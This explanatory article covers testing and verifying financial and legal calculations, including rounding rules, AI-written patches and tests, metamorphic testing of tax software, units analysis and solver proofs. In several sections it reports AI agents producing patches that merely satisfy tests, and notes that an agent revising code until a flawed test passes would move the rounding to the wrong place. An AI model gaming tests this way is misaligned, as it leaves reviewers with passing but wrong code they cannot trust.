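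The researchers found an error in OpenFisca that was unrelated to the missing option. The benefit normally has an income cap, but families with one child in France's overseas territories are exempt. OpenFisca applied the cap to them. Comparing the code with a complete statement of the law exposed the error, which the test cases had missed. The project corrected it after the researchers reported it.

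A legal expert's review does not guarantee that a Catala program is correct. The researchers showed 18 law students a Catala version of part of the US tax code in which they had deliberately reversed a comparison, writing "greater than or equal" instead of "less than or equal". After a question session, seven students were willing to certify the code, but only two of them had spotted the error, so the other five would have approved a faulty rule. The students had no programming experience and had first seen the language that day, and the researchers found the result encouraging.

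Writing rules in Catala also takes time. Programmers and tax lawyers needed four two-hour sessions to write out about 15% of that part of the tax code. For the shop's invoice, half a page of text and a few worked examples would be enough to specify the calculation.

### Dates that need rounding

Date calculations can also need rounding. Two years after 29 February 2004 would be 29 February 2006, which does not exist. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, found that Java's standard date library gives 28 February, while `date`, a common command-line tool, gives 1 March. If a price or benefit changes on that anniversary, the choice of software determines the amount due on 28 February.

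Catala used to rely on a library that computed one month after 31 January as 3 March in non-leap years. Monat and colleagues replaced it with one that, by default, stops the program with an error whenever a date needs rounding, because rounding up or down is a legal rule that programmers should not choose by accident. A programmer can set the direction for part of a program, and should justify it with a legal reference or interpretation. The French code of civil procedure, for example, rounds deadlines down, but other branches of French law may use a different rule or have none.

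The order of operations also matters for dates. If a nonexistent date is rounded down to the last day of the month, adding one month to 31 March gives 30 April, and adding another gives 30 May. Adding two months at once gives 31 May. A patch that calculates each subscription renewal from the previous one can bill on different days than a patch that always counts from the start date. Any rule that mentions months or years should specify the starting date and what to do when the resulting day does not exist.

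Stopping the program can delay a benefit or invoice that someone is waiting for. Monat and colleagues therefore built an analysis that checks, before the program runs, whether rounding up and rounding down could lead to different outcomes. It automatically found two such calculations in the Catala program for French housing benefits. The researchers found 16 more after extracting some durations by hand, although ten of the problems could occur only with dates before 2023.

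Some of the housing rules left unclear when a person born on 29 February reaches a certain age. The researchers chose to round up and tried to contact the government agencies for a ruling. They also suggested calculating the result both ways and using the one that favours the recipient, in keeping with how French courts interpret social security law.

A company can adopt the same policy for agents by instructing them to stop and ask when an entry in the written rule is missing or undecided. The agents will finish fewer tasks without help, but they will not settle accounting questions by using a library's default.

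### Repair plans and wrong patches

*BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how a written plan affects patches. Before the repair starts, the system collects the failing tests, the surrounding code and the comments that document the faulty function. A language model then writes a plan, but not the patch itself, covering the function's purpose, the rules the fix must satisfy, where the code breaks them and what kind of change it needs.

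In a separate session, the same model then checks the plan against the evidence, looking for unsupported claims, wrong locations, missing cases and vague instructions. The model can revise the plan in the first session, with up to three rounds of checking. If no plan passes, the repair agent works without one.

Su and colleagues tested this on 835 Java bugs with two models and two repair agents, RepairAgent and ReinFix. They judged a passing patch correct if it matched the developers' fix or, on inspection, did what the developers intended. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

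| Agent and model | Plan | Passed the tests | Correct | Wrong share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 77 | 66 | 14% |
| RepairAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 238 | 204 | 14% |
| RepairAgent, GPT-6-Luna | No | 74 | 59 | 20% |
| RepairAgent, GPT-6-Luna | Yes | 336 | 256 | 24% |
| ReinFix, DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 288 | 192 | 33% |
| ReinFix, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 385 | 309 | 20% |
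| ReinFix, GPT-6-Luna | No | 293 | 203 | 31% |
| ReinFix, GPT-6-Luna | Yes | 407 | 327 | 20% |

Plans led to many more correct patches in all four cases, but they made a passing patch more likely to be correct only with ReinFix. With RepairAgent, the share of passing patches that were wrong stayed the same or rose slightly, so the number of wrong ones grew too. With RepairAgent and GPT-6-Luna, the number of wrong patches that passed rose from 15 to 80. A company using that combination would get more correct patches, but also more wrong ones to catch in review.

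Su and colleagues also tested RepairAgent with GPT-6-Luna after removing parts of the system. Without the documentation, the share of passing patches that were wrong rose from 24% to 34%. Without the failing tests or the surrounding code, far fewer patches passed, but the share that were wrong stayed at 23% to 24%. This suggests that written descriptions of the intended behaviour help an agent avoid fixes that merely satisfy the tests. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

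Many approved plans still led to incorrect patches. GPT-6-Luna approved plans for 813 of the 835 bugs, and RepairAgent fixed 256 of those correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2 approved plans for 246 bugs, of which 159 led to correct patches. Because the same model writes and checks the plan, it can approve its own misreading of a rule.

### When the written rule is wrong

People also make mistakes when they copy or summarise a rule. HCL Software's *Euro currency guidelines*, a help page for developers, says that euro conversion rates "are rounded or truncated when making conversions", which the regulation forbids. The rest of the page is mostly accurate and correctly warns against inverse rates, so an agent would have little reason to doubt the incorrect line.

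An example beside the text can expose such an error. The software company Infor says its "normal" rounding method rounds down values ending in five or lower, but the table next to that description shows 5.50 rounded up to 6. A reader who compares the two can tell that one is wrong, but not which one.

Two summaries of the same law can also differ in a way that seldom affects the result. According to evroto.bg, a Bulgarian wage converted to euros is rounded up if the third decimal is above zero. According to CMS, it is rounded up if any digit after the second decimal is above zero. Both rules convert 1,000 leva to 511.30 euros. But 1,200 leva is 613.550257 euros before rounding. Because the third decimal is zero and the later ones are not, the first rule gives 613.55 and the second gives 613.56.

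A payroll developer could write tests from either summary and see them all pass. The official accounting instructions, also on evroto.bg, refer to Article 45 of Bulgaria's euro law for this rounding, so the developer should check the wording there. A second person can also help by working out a few examples directly from the law, without seeing the written rule, including an amount such as 1,200 leva for which the possible readings give different results.

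## Designing tests that expose calculation errors

Once the shop has written down its rule, a developer can work out the correct tax on any invoice without looking at a patch. The developer can start with hand-picked examples, which take the least time, then generate invoices to cover amounts nobody thought of, compare results with other software to find cases the rule's author overlooked, and plant faults to see which mistakes the tests would still miss.

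### Ties and boundary values

A test of the rounding mode needs an amount that the modes round differently. At 10% tax, a net amount of 2.05 gives exactly 0.205, a tie that rounds half-up to 0.21 and half-even to 0.20. Some ties don't distinguish the modes, since both round the tax on 2.15 to 0.22. At 19% tax, 0.50 and 1.50 both produce ties, but only 1.50 gives different results under the two modes.

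Amounts one cent on either side of the tie help to catch other mistakes.

| Net amount | Exact tax | Line half-up | Line half-even | Total half-up (correct) | Total truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 | 0.204 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.05 | 0.205 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2.06 | 0.206 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

All four patches return the same result for 2.04, but a patch that always rounded up would return 0.21. The developer should write the amounts as text, as in `Decimal("2.05")`, because the binary floating-point value for 2.05 is slightly below 2.05 and would make the correct patch return 0.20.

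The line half-up patch passes all three tests because each invoice has only one line. An invoice with two lines of 2.05 exposes it, because the patch charges 0.42 when the exact tax is 0.41. The same invoice exposes the line half-even patch, which charges 0.40, but not the patch that truncates the total, because the exact tax has no fraction of a cent to drop. An invoice with two lines of 1.04 exposes all three wrong patches, but it contains no tie, so a patch that rounded the total half-even would still pass.

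The rule's other entries need examples too. An invoice with no lines should have a tax of 0.00, but the correct patch stops with an error because Python sums an empty list to the integer 0, which has no `quantize` method. The function's comment limits it to one or more amounts, so the code that calls it has to handle empty invoices and needs its own test. For a change of tax rate, the developer should test deliveries on the last day of the old rate and the first day of the new one, and an order placed before the change and delivered after it.

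### Properties on generated inputs

A property-based test checks whether a general statement holds for many inputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides a property-based test into a generator, which produces valid inputs, and a test oracle. The Python library Hypothesis runs such tests on 100 inputs by default.

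Under the shop's rule, splitting a line in two must not change the tax, because the program rounds only the total:

```python
cents = st.integers(1, 100_000).map(lambda n: Decimal(n) / 100)

@given(a=cents, b=cents)
def test_splitting_a_line(a, b):
    assert tax([a + b]) == tax([a, b])
```

This test needs no expected amount. The line half-up patch fails it if the last digits of *a* and *b* are both below 5 but add up to at least 5, or are both at least 5 but add up to less than 15. That covers 25 of the 100 possible digit pairs, so a hundred random splits would almost certainly include a failure. Hypothesis then looks for a smaller failing example, probably lines of 0.01 and 0.04. The patch charges no tax on them separately but 0.01 on them together. The line half-even patch also fails this test.

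The patch that truncates the total passes, because splitting a line leaves the total unchanged. A limit on the rounding error exposes it:

```python
@given(lines=st.lists(cents, min_size=1, max_size=20))
def test_within_half_a_cent(lines):
    exact = sum(lines) * Decimal("0.1")
    assert abs(tax(lines) - exact) <= Decimal("0.005")
```

For a net amount of 3.19, the exact tax is 0.319 and truncation gives 0.31, which is 0.9 of a cent too low. On single-line invoices, this test catches only the truncating patch. On longer invoices, the errors from each line add up, so the test also catches both per-line patches. With three lines of 1.05, one patch's total is 1.5 cents too high and the other's is 1.5 cents too low. Because the test calculates the exact tax itself, it could use the same wrong tax rate as the program, but it does not repeat the rounding.

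A patch that rounded the total half-even would pass both property tests, because splitting a line would not change its result and its error would never exceed half a cent. The tie test at 2.05 is still necessary to catch it.

Some properties sound reasonable but are false:

```python
assert tax([a, b]) == tax([a]) + tax([b])
```

The correct patch can fail a test that requires the tax on an invoice to equal the sum of the taxes on its lines. For two lines of 1.04, the tax on the invoice is 0.21, but the tax on each line is 0.10, which adds up to 0.20. Both per-line patches pass the test on every invoice because they calculate exactly this sum. An agent that revises its code until the test passes would move the rounding from the total to the lines.

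The two amounts can differ by at most (*n* + 1)/2 cents, because rounding to the nearest cent changes each of the *n* lines by at most half a cent and the total by at most another half. For three lines of 1.05, this limit is two cents, and the gap reaches it if the program rounds the lines half-even, for a sum of 0.30, and the total half-up, to 0.32. If it rounds both half-up, the gap is one cent. A test that allowed any gap up to this limit would accept the correct patch, but also both per-line patches.

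Testing the rule for leftover cents requires more than one property. The tax amounts printed on the lines must add up to the invoice's total tax, but amounts of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12 meet that requirement for three lines of 1.05 taxed at 10%. Requiring each line's tax to be less than a cent from its exact share of 0.105 rules out the 0.12. A worked example must then specify which lines get the extra cents.

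### Metamorphic tests of tax software

The line-splitting test is also a metamorphic test, because it checks how two outputs of the same program relate. Such tests are particularly useful when correct answers are hard to obtain. Working out an invented household's income tax may take an expert, but anyone can see that a blind taxpayer entitled to a larger deduction should not owe more than an otherwise identical sighted one.

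In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) worked with tax experts to derive 16 metamorphic relations from US tax publications. They based the approach on the legal principle of precedent, under which similar cases should have similar outcomes. Their tool, TenForty, generates a random taxpayer, changes selected details and compares the two results.

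TenForty tested the 2018 to 2021 versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. One relation covered the income limit for the earned income tax credit, which reduces tax for people with low and moderate incomes. For 2020, married couples filing jointly could claim the credit only if their adjusted gross income was no more than $56,844. TenForty generated more than 18,000 tests of this relation in 15 minutes, and the 2020 version failed all of them because it did not check the limit properly. Other failures occurred when the calculated result was very close to zero, or when a new version let users choose an option that earlier versions had not offered.

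Deriving the relations by hand took time, so Srinivas, Das and colleagues tried using language models in *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and a much smaller model, Alpaca, 33 properties in plain English to translate into logical formulas. Two of the researchers graded the results from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (matching the expert version). With two worked examples in the instructions, GPT-3.5's best average for complete formulas was 3.16, or roughly one mistake per formula. The models often omitted the condition that the two taxpayers must otherwise be identical. They also copied "greater than or equal" from an example when the new property needed the opposite, which would produce a test that rejects correct software.

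*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes Synedrion, a system that combines code generation and metamorphic testing. One agent converts a tax publication into structured rules and descriptions of the functions needed. Two agents write the code and a senior agent reviews it. A fifth agent generates metamorphic tests and sends any failures back for repair.

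Comparing two taxpayers at a time can miss a systematic error. In the researchers' example, a single person pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next part, and so owes $2,168 on an income of $20,000. A program that applied 12% to the whole income would calculate $2,400 but still pass a test that checks that a higher income never means less tax.

Synedrion also uses higher-order tests, which compare rates of change across several incomes. Suppose the tax rate rises from 12% to 22% at $40,525, and the agent chooses incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. Between the lowest two, tax should rise by 12% of the extra income. Between the lowest and the highest, the average rate on the extra income should be 17.75%. The test checks only that the rate is higher over the wider range, so it catches a flat tax but would miss a threshold wrongly placed at $41,000.

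The researchers tried three models on six tasks, generating ten programs for each. They graded the programs with test cases taken from a reference program they had written by hand. The table gives the share of these test cases that the worst of the ten programs passed on the hardest task, which covered retirement payments and early-withdrawal penalties.

| Model | Model alone | With rule-writing and review agents | Plus pairwise tests | Plus higher-order tests |
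|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 78% | 86% | 93% |

Structuring the rules and reviewing the code produced most of the improvement. Metamorphic testing then added 15 to 24 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the extra rounds of revision. Higher-order testing also raised the number of tokens the models processed on this task from about 111,000 to 450,000. All three models are old, and newer ones may need less help.

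Experts can make mistakes in the relations too. One formula in the paper is supposed to reject a flat tax by comparing two rates of increase within the 12% bracket, but a flat 12% tax passes because both rates are 12%. Another formula requires a blind taxpayer to owe strictly less than a sighted one, which correct software would violate whenever both owe nothing. Running each relation on a few cases with known answers would catch these mistakes.

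### Comparing the patch with an old system

A differential test runs two programs on the same input and reports where their results differ. The shop's program returned the unrounded tax before the patch, so the patched result should be within half a cent of the old one. This is the same as the earlier half-cent test, except that the old program supplies the exact amount.

Suppose the shop still has its previous accounting package, which rounds the tax on each line half-up. On random two-line invoices, the patch that rounds the same way matches the package every time, while the correct patch differs from it on about a quarter of them. If the shop assumed that the package was right, it would choose the wrong patch.

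When the patch and the old system disagree, a reviewer should first check that the input is valid, since results for an invoice with a negative price do not show how ordinary sales are handled. The reviewer should then work out the tax from the written rule before looking at either result, because either or both may be wrong. If the rule does not cover the case, the person responsible for the accounts has to decide it and add the decision to the rule. Otherwise the case would stay undecided, like most of the PatchDiff differences that researchers inspected.

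Wu and colleagues report that invalid inputs or flawed reference fixes caused some false alarms in an earlier experiment. They also describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers assessing each one. All five agreed on only 118 patches. The developers had not maintained the projects, so they may not have known the unwritten requirements.

If a quarter of all invoices differ, there are too many to examine individually, so the shop should group the differences by cause. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues did this with decision trees, simple models that describe failing inputs as a series of conditions. Here, grouping by number of lines would show that the correct patch and the old package disagree only on invoices with at least two lines. The shop can record that explanation, keep a few of the invoices as tests with the correct amounts, and investigate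 any difference on a single-line invoice separately.

Developers without an old system can compare several new programs with one another. Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate ten versions of several tax calculations. They ran each version on random taxpayers and ranked it partly by how often it gave the most common answer. The ranking also used an automated measure of similarity to the instructions and any existing code. In one example, that measure barely distinguished a faulty update (0.972) from a correct one (0.977).

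Even with both measures, the top-ranked GPT-4 programs were between 43% and 100% accurate when the model had not seen the previous year's code. Majority voting also fails when several programs make mistakes that produce the same amount. On an invoice with two lines of 1.04, the three wrong patches all return 0.20, so the vote selects 0.20 instead of the correct 0.21.

### Planting faults to check the tests

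Mutation testing makes small changes to a program and runs the tests on each changed version. If every test still passes, the suite cannot detect that change. After the Balancer attack, Trail of Bits recommended this method for finding gaps in test suites, including those that execute all of the code.

The shop can create mutants by editing the correct patch. Replacing `ROUND_HALF_UP` with `ROUND_DOWN` produces the patch that truncates the total, and moving the rounding inside the sum produces the patch that rounds each line half-up. Replacing `ROUND_HALF_UP` with `ROUND_HALF_EVEN` produces a new mutant that rounds the total half-even. General mutation tools often swap only operators and constants, so the developer may have to write these mutants by hand.

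| Test | Line half-up | Line half-even | Total truncated | Total half-even | Total half-up (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line of 1.04, tax 0.10 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Accepted |
| One line of 2.05, tax 0.21 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Accepted |
| Two lines of 2.05, tax 0.41 | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Accepted |
| Two lines of 1.04, tax 0.21 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Accepted |
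| Splitting a line changes nothing | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Accepted |
| Within half a cent, one line | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Accepted |
| Within half a cent, several lines | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Accepted |
| False property: separate taxes add up | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Rejected |
| Same result as the old per-line package | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Rejected |

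Only the tie test at 2.05 catches the half-even mutant without rejecting the correct patch. A suite with every other sound test in the table would catch all three original wrong patches but miss this mutant.

A mutant can survive even when no test is missing. At 20% tax, ties never occur, so the half-even mutant gives the same results as the correct patch. The developer can keep the 10% tests or add one at another rate, in case the tax rate changes.

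Tests also need to change when the rule they check changes. Trail of Bits has often seen teams write a set of generated tests and then stop maintaining it. Its example is a function that rounds up until a later update requires it to round down. Tests that check the updated property would fail if the function still rounded up.

### Generating inputs for legal code

Tax and benefit rules often contain many conditions, and a person writing test examples can easily overlook a combination. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that finds such combinations in programs written in Catala, a language for legal rules. The tool runs a program on one input and records the conditions that determined its path. It then reverses the last condition and uses a solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to find an input that takes the other path. It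 repeats this until it has tried every path it can find.

The CUTECat paper uses the example of a 20% income tax, with a 10% rate for incomes up to $10,000 and a 15% rate for households with three or more children. Starting from a household with no income and no children, CUTECat produces four test cases. In one of them, a household has no income and three children, so it qualifies for both reduced rates. The example law has no rule for choosing between them, so the program reports a conflict, which a lawyer has to resolve.

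CUTECat generated 186,390 tests for French rental housing benefits in 6 hours and 37 minutes. It found a conflict in the rules for someone who rents a single bedroom and shares it with roommates. A researcher had already found this conflict by hand and asked the relevant authorities, who thought the case unlikely and gave no ruling.

The researchers also evaluated CUTECat with mutation testing, creating 20 faulty versions of the housing program by removing or duplicating exceptions or reversing conditions. CUTECat found all 20 faults, in 0.55 seconds on average. But it detects errors that stop the program, such as two conflicting rules or no applicable rule, so it would miss a wrong tax rate.

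Developers couldn't check 186,390 expected amounts by hand, but they can run the same inputs through two versions of a program and compare the results. CUTECat revealed that Catala programs translated into Python sometimes rounded differently from the reference version. Goutagny and colleagues reported the mismatch and supplied a fix.

CUTECat can choose round amounts, preferably multiples of 100, to make manual checks easier. It did so for 87% of the 17,435 tests in a restricted version of the housing program. Such amounts are a poor choice for financial code because they rarely produce ties. A calculation without conditions, such as the shop's tax on a single-line invoice, also has only one path, so a tool of this kind could stop after one input, and the developer would still have to add inputs that produce ties.

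### Tests written by AI models

An agent can write most of these tests, but it may not write good ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI-written tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones. The researchers collected 82,579 patches for 619 programming tasks, an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. They had twelve combinations of model and agent write tests, then ran those tests on every patch.

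The best combination used GPT-5.6-sol. Its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix in 59.29% of tasks. They did this and also classified every sampled patch correctly in only 57 tasks (9.21%). This standard is strict, because one misclassified patch out of more than a hundred counts as failure. The researchers had also removed tasks that were easy for several models.

The averages over individual patches are more useful for deciding whether to rely on such tests. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of wrong patches and accepting 76.47% of correct ones, although they classified all the patches correctly in only 5.49% of tasks.

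One task was to let the Caddy web server listen on several default addresses. The official tests checked the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6-sol's test did not, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. Its test also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The task description mentioned neither requirement. Wu and colleagues point out that the labels come from the official tests, so an error in those tests would make some labels wrong.

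Property-based tests avoid some of these problems, as long as the property comes from a written rule. For *PBT-Bench* (2026), Jing, Wang and colleagues planted 365 bugs that the existing tests missed in 40 Python libraries. Agents had to find them using the documentation. When told to write property-based tests, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs.

When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 only for a test that exposed a fault, it usually stopped after finding one bug, and it found 39.3% of the bugs overall. When they told it to use Hypothesis and cover the documentation, it found about 81%. A developer who wants tests for the shop's rule should therefore ask the agent to cover every entry rather than to look for a bug.

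Jing and colleagues also examined a sample of the failures. In 31% of those with property-based tests, the agent had filtered out the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In another 31%, it had generated values from the wrong range. Either mistake could hide a faulty patch in tests of the shop's invoices. If the generator produced only whole amounts such as 3.00, all four patches would pass, because 10% of a whole amount never includes a fraction of a cent.

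Agents can also write tests that require behaviour nobody intended. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 from the higher-ranked 80% and judged 56% of them valid. In one valid report, the agent had found that a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative values from a distribution that cannot contain any. In one mistaken report, it assumed that an object with "Dict" in its name should behave like a Python dictionary, which the object's maintainers had never intended. The agent made this mistake even though its instructions told it to test only properties supported by the code or its documentation.

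Naziri and colleagues used the same agent design with newer models to test more complicated software. They filed 180 bug reports across ten programs, including databases and compilers. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the other 136, maintainers confirmed 65, rejected 3, and had not yet responded to the rest. The agent took the property from documentation in 78% of its tests. Most of the bugs were wrong results rather than crashes, which is encouraging for testing financial code, although none of the ten programs handles billing or tax.

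The shop can check an agent's tests as SWEPatchTest does, by running them on patches the shop has already judged. If a test fails on the total half-up patch, the shop should find out why before letting an agent change the code to pass that test. If every test passes on one of the wrong patches or on the half-even mutant, the agent needs to write another test.

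## Checking units and proving calculations

Tests can miss errors on inputs they don't include, so developers can also check the code itself. They can use units analysis to look for formulas that mix incompatible quantities, such as ether and dollars. They can also use an equivalence proof, which is a machine-checked demonstration that two programs give the same output on every input within a stated model. Units analysis takes less work, but only an equivalence proof can show that two programs round the same way.

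### Units and scale

Most numbers in a financial program have a unit. An invoice total may be in cents and a price in dollars per ether, while a tax rate is a ratio with no unit. Multiplying or dividing two values also multiplies or divides their units. A program may add, subtract or compare two values only if their units match, and the result of a formula must have the unit that the rest of the program uses for it.

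Moonwell needed the price of one cbETH in dollars. Rekt describes the correct calculation as a product of two numbers, and the units balance because ether cancels out:

```
(ether / cbETH) × (dollars / ether) = dollars / cbETH
```

The deployed configuration supplied only the first factor, a value in ether per cbETH, where the lending contracts required dollars per cbETH. A reviewer could have found the mismatch by comparing the units, without knowing what cbETH was worth. But this check works only if the units are labelled correctly. If someone had labelled the ratio as a dollar price, the units would have appeared to match.

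Checking units can also expose a wrong formula that gives the right answer on convenient test values. Trail of Bits' *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* gives the example of an exchange pool that holds *A* units of one token and *B* units of another. The price of the second token in terms of the first is *A*/*B*. A mistaken formula divides *A* by the pool's liquidity, √(*AB*), which gives √(*A*/*B*), the square root of a price. For a pool with 400 of the first token and 100 of the second, the mistaken formula gives 2 instead of 4. For a pool with 100 of each, both formulas give 1, so a test on that pool would pass.

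Programs can also confuse two scales for the same unit, such as 1.05 dollars and 105 cents. Trail of Bits therefore recommends recording the scale with the unit. In its notation, `D18{tok}` means tokens stored as a whole number with 18 decimal places. An invoice amount stored as 105 cents would be `D2{dollar}`. If the shop's price service and its invoicing program both used these labels, a reviewer could see that one sends 105 where the other expects 1.05, even if the tests used a stand-in for the service.

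In an audit of the company CAP Labs, Trail of Bits found a price function that passed a token's number of decimals to a conversion that expected an amount. Suppose the token has 18 decimals and one share is worth 1.05 tokens. The function should convert the 10^18 smallest units that make up one share, but it converts only 18 of them. It then divides the result by 18, which would cancel the mistake if the conversion were exact. But if it rounds the value of those 18 units down from 18.9 to 18, the calculated value of a share is 1.00 instead of 1.05. A test with shares worth exactly 1.00 would still pass.

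Some languages check units automatically. In F#, a developer can declare a value in dollars per token, and the compiler rejects formulas whose units do not match. Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, has no such feature, so developers record units in comments and variable names. Comments can go out of date because the compiler does not check them.

### Errors that units cannot catch

All four patches for the shop's invoice pass a units check. Each multiplies an amount in cents by a tax rate, which has no unit, so the result is in cents, and rounding does not change that. The rounded inverse rate for converting leva also passes, because 0.51129 has the right unit, euros per lev.

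More detailed labels catch more errors. If the shop labels prices with and without tax as different units, a reviewer can see when the program adds tax to a price that already includes it. *Towards Finding Accounting Errors in Smart Contracts* (2024) describes a checker that tracks token units, scaling factors and financial types. Financial types can distinguish interest from debt, for example, although both are amounts of the same token.

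A units check can also flag a correct formula. Some exchange pools add the amounts of two different tokens, which is normally a mistake, like adding dollars to euros. Trail of Bits explains that these pools hold only tokens designed to have nearly equal value, so the formula treats them as one unit. A reviewer has to decide whether the exception is justified and should record the reason.

Rounding direction needs its own analysis, and Trail of Bits released a tool for this, roundme, in 2023. According to its documentation on docs.rs, the user enters a formula and chooses whether the result should round up or down, and the tool works out the direction for each operation. In a sum, each term rounds the same way as the total. In a division of positive numbers, the divisor rounds the opposite way from the result, because a smaller divisor gives a larger result.

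In Balancer's formula, a larger scaled amount meant a larger payment, so both had to be rounded up. This kind of analysis works for calculations that must always favour one side. It doesn't help with the shop's half-up rule, which raises some amounts and lowers others.

### An AI tool for labelling units

Adding units to a large codebase by hand takes a long time. In March 2026, Trail of Bits released a plugin that does it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* contrasts the plugin with prompts that ask a model to find bugs. The plugin uses the model mainly to label quantities, then looks for labels that conflict.

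It works in four phases:

1. Discovery: an agent identifies the basic units in the code and common combinations of them, and saves the list in a file.
2. Annotation: several agents add units in comments beside variables, function arguments and complicated formulas.
3. Propagation: agents extend the labels to the functions that call this code or that it calls. They correct labels that were too general, and flag conflicts they cannot resolve.
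4. Validation: agents check assignments, arithmetic, function calls and returned values for mismatches, then report them by severity.

Trail of Bits tested the plugin on unit errors from several unpublished audits, with ten samples per codebase. The test measured recall, the share of known errors that a method finds.

| Method | Average recall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin | 93% | 12% |
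| Plain prompt | 50% | 20% |

The firm tested its own tool, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the audits are unpublished. The announcement also omits the numbers of errors and false alarms. A tool that flagged every formula would have 100% recall, so a company would need to know how many warnings its reviewers would have to read. The test contained only unit errors, so the 93% figure does not measure how well the tool detects rounding-mode errors.

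The plugin's instructions, published as Trail of Bits' *Dimensional Analysis*, limit its findings to mismatched units, wrong scales and incorrect conversions. They also tell the model to guess when it is unsure of a unit, flag the guess as uncertain and continue without waiting for approval. A person should therefore check the flagged unit labels and those on data from outside the program. For a price feed, that means reading the provider's documentation to see whether the number is a ratio or a dollar price.

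Trail of Bits recommends keeping the list of units and the comments in the codebase. The next agent to edit the formula can then see that a value is in ether per cbETH, and a reviewer can check the patch against the same label.

### How a solver compares two programs

CUTECat uses a solver to find test inputs. A developer can also use one to compare two programs, by asking it for an input on which their outputs differ. Suppose the shop gives 10% off totals of 100.00 or more, and a patch accidentally changes "100.00 or more" to "more than 100.00". The comparison works like this:

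1. A symbol, *t*, replaces the invoice total, so it can represent any permitted amount.
2. A translator turns each program into a formula. The old one is "0.9*t* if *t* ≥ 100, otherwise *t*". The new one has *t* > 100 instead.
3. The developer asks for a *t* of zero or more that makes the two formulas unequal.
4. The solver combines the conditions. The formulas can differ only if *t* ≥ 100 is true and *t* > 100 is false, so *t* must be 100.

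At 100.00, the old program charges 90.00 and the new one charges 100.00. This input is a counterexample, which the developer can add to the tests. In the same way, Blain's solver found the income of 191,950 that exposed the faulty tax brackets.

If no input satisfies the conditions, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves, without trying each amount, that the formulas always agree. The solver may also run out of time, which proves nothing.

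The proof covers only the formulas and the permitted inputs. The real programs can still differ if the translator misrepresents one of them or the developer excludes refunds from the inputs.

### Ironproof's results

Blain, who founded the company that sells Ironproof, tested the tool on 2,345 COBOL programs. Ironproof translates each program into Python using fixed rules, without a language model. It then converts both versions into formulas and gives them to Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research.

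| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| No output that Ironproof could express as a formula | 1,563 |
| Proved equivalent | 606 |
| Only some outputs proved | 101 |
| Failure in Ironproof itself | 75 |
| Proved different | 0 |
| Total | 2,345 |

The first group mostly used files, databases, loops or text operations. Ironproof proved 77.5% of the other 782 programs equivalent. But Blain had written or generated 491 of these, and Ironproof proved 453 of those 491 equivalent. It proved only 52.6% of the 291 programs by other people equivalent.

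Most of the proofs covered only one calculation. Of the 606 proved programs, 540 took no input, so each could run in only one way, and running both versions once and comparing the results would test the same behaviour. Another 37 read input, but Ironproof's formulas left it out, so each proof covered only one of many possible runs. In the remaining 29, some input could vary, but it affected a proved output in only 14. Only those 14 proofs were more useful than a test, because they covered many values of an input that affected a proved output.

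Blain also compared proved translations with a real COBOL system. On 26 August 2026, an earlier version of Ironproof had proofs for 113 programs by other people, and 49 of those programs could run from start to finish. In 24 of the 49, the Python translation and the COBOL program differed in at least one value, although Ironproof had proved them equivalent. These were the simplest programs in the group. Blain has not repeated the comparison on the current version.

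The main cause was truncation. A COBOL variable has a fixed number of digits, and COBOL drops any extra decimals when it stores a result, unless the code specifies rounding. Ironproof's formulas use exact fractions with no limit on their length. Suppose a program calculates a tax of 0.105, stores it in a variable with two decimals and multiplies it by three. COBOL stores 0.10 and gets 0.30, while the formula keeps 0.105 and gets 0.315.

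The formulas could also differ from the Python program they were supposed to represent. In 18 of the 49 programs, the Python code behaved differently from Ironproof's model of it when run. In 13 of those, the model matched the real COBOL result but the finished Python program did not, because its entry point called an empty function.

Ironproof could also miss errors because it reads the COBOL code only once and uses that reading for both the translation and the proof. If it misreads an instruction, both contain the same mistake and the solver finds no difference. A test can miss an error for the same reason if the model that wrote it misinterpreted the requirement.

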